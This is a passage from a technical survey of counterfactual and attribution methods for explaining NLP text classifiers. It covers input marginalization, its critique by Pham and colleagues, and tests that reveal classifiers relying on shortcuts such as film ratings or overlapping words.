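Suppose a sentiment classifier has learned to label any review that names a certain director negative, because the director's films got poor reviews in the training data. If the director's name isn't among the language model's 50 suggestions, the search never tries it. The search instead returns edits such as "dull" to "superb", which make the classifier look more sensible than it is. A failed search is also weak evidence that the classifier is robust, because the search tries only the suggested words.

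The language model also influences which of the classifier's real responses appear in the explanation. A model trained on film reviews might fill the gap with "gripping" and one trained on restaurant reviews might fill it with "delicious", and both words may flip the same classifier. Altmeyer and colleagues object to using a second model to generate realistic counterfactuals because the explanation then depends partly on what that model has learned about realistic examples, not only on the classifier.

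The strength of this objection depends on how much the classifier contributes to the search. Madsen and colleagues question whether Polyjuice's counterfactuals reflect the classifier, because the classifier only filters texts that another model has written. They consider MiCE more closely tied to the classifier, whose gradients determine which words to mask. Masked-language-model replacement also uses the classifier to choose among the suggestions, and usually to choose the position. CLOSS relies on the classifier even more, because it generates its suggestions inside the classifier's network.

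*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful counterfactual image. The image must be realistic, its close neighbours must also get the new label, and the change must be in the direction that crosses the classifier's decision boundary most directly. HotFlip's formula gives higher scores to word changes that align with the gradient but ignores realism, while language-model replacement does more to keep the text realistic than to align the change with the gradient.

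Neither HotFlip nor masked-language-model replacement checks whether sentences similar to the edited one get the same label, but this is easy to do for text. If the classifier labels "The plot was superb" positive but "The story was superb" negative, the flip depends on more than the adjective.

### Input marginalization

Research on attribution scores provides the best test of whether natural replacements improve explanations. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) were concerned that deleting or blanking out a word creates a text unlike the classifier's training data. In one example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a blank padding token lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look important.

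Their remedy is to average the classifier's output over the words that BERT would put in the gap:

$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i}) \; p(y \mid x_{i \to w})$$

The first factor is BERT's probability for word $w$ at position $i$, and the second is the classifier's probability for label $y$ with that word in place. In the example, the word "not" would lower the classifier's output to 0.457, but BERT gives it a probability of only 0.002, so it barely affects the average.

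The word's importance is the resulting drop in log-odds:

$$I_i = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(y \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})}{1 - p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

An exact average would take one run of the classifier for each of BERT's 30,522 tokens. Kim and colleagues leave out tokens with a probability below 0.00001, which reduces this to a mean of 791 runs per position. The resulting scores have a correlation of 0.9999 with the exact ones.

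"Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization" tested its method by replacing the highest-scoring words in 700 film-review sentences with words drawn from BERT's predictions, until a fifth of the tokens had changed. If the scores are accurate, the classifier's confidence should fall quickly, giving a small area under the confidence curve. The area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for scores from an unknown-word token, and 0.528 for scores from blanking words out. Input marginalization also gave neutral words smaller scores on average, 0.053 compared with 0.175 for blanking.

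Another result from Kim and colleagues shows how much the language model can affect an explanation. When ordinary BERT filled the gaps, the words "film" and "movie" scored 0.256 and 0.631 in two reviews. When BERT had been trained further on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321. Kim and colleagues reasonably regard the new scores as better, since neither word expresses an opinion. But the classifier was the same, so the change came entirely from the language model.

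### Why predictable words score near zero

Pham and colleagues found a flaw in averaging the classifier's output over the words BERT puts in the gap. BERT can put the original word back, which leaves the output unchanged. If BERT is nearly certain of the original word, the average stays close to the original output, however much the classifier depends on that word.

Suppose BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.98 and a single alternative the remaining 0.02. The classifier's output is 0.95 with the original word, 0.10 with the alternative, and 0.30 if the word is deleted. The average is

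$$0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.933$$

Marginalizing over the word lowers the predicted probability by only 0.017, while deleting it lowers the probability by 0.65. In log-odds, the scores are about 0.45 and 5.47. Either replacing or deleting the word would turn a confident prediction into the opposite label, yet marginalization makes the word look almost irrelevant.

If BERT gives the original word probability $q$, the drop in the classifier's probability can't be larger than $1 - q$. In the premise "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 because "air balloons" follows it, so the word scores close to zero for any classifier. Such words are common. BERT's first guess matched the original word 49% of the time on film-review sentences, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC. When it matched, BERT gave the word an average probability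 between 0.81 and 0.86.

### Testing the scores again

Pham and colleagues also argue that the original evaluation favoured input marginalization, because both the method and the test used BERT to replace words. They ran the test twice, once with BERT replacing the highest-scoring words and once with the words simply deleted. The table compares input marginalization with leave-one-out by deletion, and lower values are better:

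| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | BERT replaces them | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Film-review sentences | deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI | BERT replaces them | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI | deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method did better in the test that altered texts in the same way as the method, so neither test can decide between them.

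Retraining the classifier reduces the problem of unfamiliar texts. Pham and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of words from every film-review example, trained five new classifiers on what was left, and measured their accuracy. Lower accuracy means that the scores better identified the words the classifiers needed. Accuracy was 74.59% after removing words chosen by leave-one-out, 76.22% after removing those chosen by input marginalization, and 89.22% after removing random words.

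The difference between the two methods was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but there was no significant difference in the five other comparisons, which involved removing more words or using BERT to replace them. With six comparisons, one result this strong could easily arise by chance. The retraining results show that both methods work far better than random choice, but provide no evidence that natural replacements help.

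In another test, they replaced the classifier's final layer with random values, which should change the explanation. On film-review sentences, the scores of 62.27% of words changed sign under input marginalization, compared with 71.41% under leave-one-out. Two unrelated sets of scores would disagree in sign about half the time by chance, so I would not conclude much from the percentages alone. The average change in score is clearer evidence. It was 0.31 under input marginalization and 0.46 under leave-one-out, which fits the finding that predictable words score near zero whatever the classifier.

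Natural replacements did help another method, LIME. It runs the classifier on many versions of a text, each with about half its words removed at random, and estimates each word's effect from the results. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps. In the retraining test, accuracy after removing the top 10%, 20% and 30% of words was 75.5%, 75.3% and 77.5% with ordinary LIME, and lower with BERT's replacements, at 74.0%, 72.2% and 70.8%. Filling the gaps did not make LIME agree better with the words people had marked as important, but the classifier may rely on different words than people do.

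The amount of damage probably explains this. A text missing one word is still close to normal, so BERT has little to repair, but when half the words are missing, the text is so badly broken that filling the gaps makes the classifier's response more meaningful.

### What this means for counterfactuals

Predictable words are mostly not a problem when the goal is a counterfactual, because a counterfactual search keeps the most effective of BERT's suggestions, whereas input marginalization averages over them. In the invented example, the alternative lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.10, so the search would return it as a counterfactual. The alternative's probability of 0.02 would matter only if it kept the word off the candidate list. But a method that used input marginalization to choose which positions to change would still have the problem, because it would rank the predictable word near the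 bottom.

The LIME result suggests that natural replacements should matter more for large edits than for one or two swaps, so language models would be more useful for MiCE's larger rewrites than for CLOSS's few swaps. This is an extrapolation, since Pham and colleagues tested word scores, not edits that had to flip a label.

### Patterns that edits have revealed

Pope and Fern read the counterfactuals and noticed that CLOSS often changed one or two sentiment words while the rest of the review still supported the original label. They suggest that a few such words may trigger the classifier's decision while it ignores most of the text. In the edited review of the *Columbo* episode, for example, "worst" outweighed praise for the plot and the cast.

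They saw a similar reliance on individual words in QNLI. One question asks "When was Luther's last sermon?", and the passage gives the date of "his last sermon". Changing "last" to "new" in the question flipped the classifier's prediction from answered to not answered. This flip is weak evidence of a flaw, since a careful reader might also conclude that the passage doesn't answer a question about a new sermon.

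An edit in the other direction is more revealing. A question asks who the "commentators" were for a Super Bowl broadcast, and the passage mentions an "agreement" but no commentators. When CLOSS changed "commentators" to "agreements", the classifier labeled the passage as answering the question. The new question makes no sense, so the shared word is the most likely reason for the flip. Pope and Fern conclude that the classifier relies heavily on overlapping words, but they support this with examples, not a count of how often overlap alone flips the label.

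Ross and colleagues went a step further and counted. They noticed that MiCE turned one enthusiastic film review negative by changing its rating from 7/10 to 4/10, even though the text remained overwhelmingly positive. To see whether this was typical, they took the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review and compared how often each token was removed or inserted with how common it was in the original reviews:

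$$\frac{p_{\text{removed}}(t)}{p(t)} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{p_{\text{inserted}}(t)}{p(t)}$$

A high ratio means edits involve token $t$ more often than its frequency would predict. When MiCE made reviews negative, the five tokens with the highest removal ratios included "10/10", "8/10", "7/10" and "9". When it made them positive, the most over-represented removals included "4/10" and "4", and the insertions included "10". Ross and colleagues conclude that the classifier may ignore the content of a review when it includes a score.

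The counts depend on MiCE's editor as well as the classifier. For this analysis, Ross and colleagues had trained the editor on the reviews' true labels, so it could have learned without the classifier that low scores go with negative reviews. The removals are better evidence about the classifier than the insertions, because the classifier's gradients helped choose what to mask. A direct test would change only the score in every review that has one and count how often the classifier's label flips.

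Edits can also suggest why a classifier made a particular mistake. In a story from RACE, a frightened passenger named Mark jokes that one flight was two trips, his first and his last. The classifier wrongly answered that Mark had flown twice. MiCE corrected the answer by rewriting the joke, which led Ross and colleagues to suggest checking whether the classifier struggles with non-literal language. One story isn't enough to establish that it does.

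### Testing a pattern on many texts

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) systematically test patterns of this kind. Their premise is that a classifier may not use every pattern in its training data. In MNLI, for example, the odds that a sentence pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears, but this doesn't show that a classifier trained on MNLI relies on the word.

One method first prompts a language model to propose surface patterns, written as short pieces of code that return true or false for any text. It keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier still predicts that label unusually often on texts that contain the pattern but have a different true label.

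For the patterns that remain, a language model edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the two sentences. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The effect is the average change in the classifier's probability for the associated label $y_k$:

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl[p(y_k \mid x_j') - p(y_k \mid x_j)\bigr]$$

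If this average is clearly below zero, removing the pattern makes the classifier less likely to choose the label. The test can also detect a pattern that contributes to decisions without determining them, because the edits don't have to flip the label.

On MNLI, the method confirmed nine of ten patterns for a BERT classifier but only six for a RoBERTa classifier. The RoBERTa classifier did not rely on the patterns associated with contradiction that affected BERT, though both were trained on the same data. Correcting the classifiers with the confirmed patterns raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, which tests whether a model classifies sentence pairs by their shared words.

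For sentiment, the method found no pattern that the classifiers exploited. This doesn't contradict the finding about film ratings, because the classifiers were different and the method can test only patterns its language model proposes. But a pattern found in one classifier shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

Another recent check asks whether a flip depends on accidents of one classifier's training. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) measures the share of flips that are genuine rather than adversarial:

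$$\text{non-adversarial rate} = \frac{N_{\text{flipped, true}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}$$

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* counts a label flip as genuine if the same edited image also flips a retrained classifier's label. The paper studies images, but the same check would be simple to run on text.

A high rate would show that the flips don't depend on one particular set of weights. It wouldn't show that the classifier uses good evidence, since two classifiers trained on the same reviews could both learn to rely on the ratings. A low rate isn't clear evidence of unfaithfulness either, because if only the deployed classifier reacts to a certain word, an edit that reveals this still describes that classifier accurately.

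### Several counterfactuals for one text

Even a faithful counterfactual may show only one of several reasons for a label. Suppose a classifier gives "The plot was dull. 3/10" a score of −3 by adding −1.5 for "dull" and −1.5 for "3/10". Replacing either "dull" with "superb" or "3/10" with "9/10", each worth +2, raises the score to 0.5 and flips the label. "Dull" and "3/10" contribute equally, but someone who saw only one edit might think that the classifier relies on only the word or rating that changed. Which edit the search returns may depend on how it breaks ties.

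In practice too, quite different edits can flip the same label. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human ones on 76 film reviews where both had flipped the classifier's label. On average, MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. Some difference is to be expected, because the human editors were trying to change the review's true sentiment.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends producing a diverse set of counterfactuals that reveals all the features a model uses. It calls a counterfactual "false" if it flips the label by changing something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an image, and leaves the real cause unchanged. The name is a little misleading, because such a counterfactual can accurately show that the model has learned a shortcut.

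Asking for more counterfactuals doesn't guarantee diversity. A search might return "superb", "excellent" and "brilliant" in the same position, which gives the same reason three times. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* measures the difference between two counterfactuals of the same image as

$$1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ describe how each one differs from the original. The value is 0 if both make the same kind of change and 1 if the changes are unrelated.

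For word swaps, a simple way to find a different reason is to search again without allowing changes at the positions already used. In the example, if the first search replaced "dull", the second would have to change the rating. If a thorough second search finds nothing, that is some evidence that the original label depended on the word in the forbidden position, because no tested change elsewhere flipped the label.
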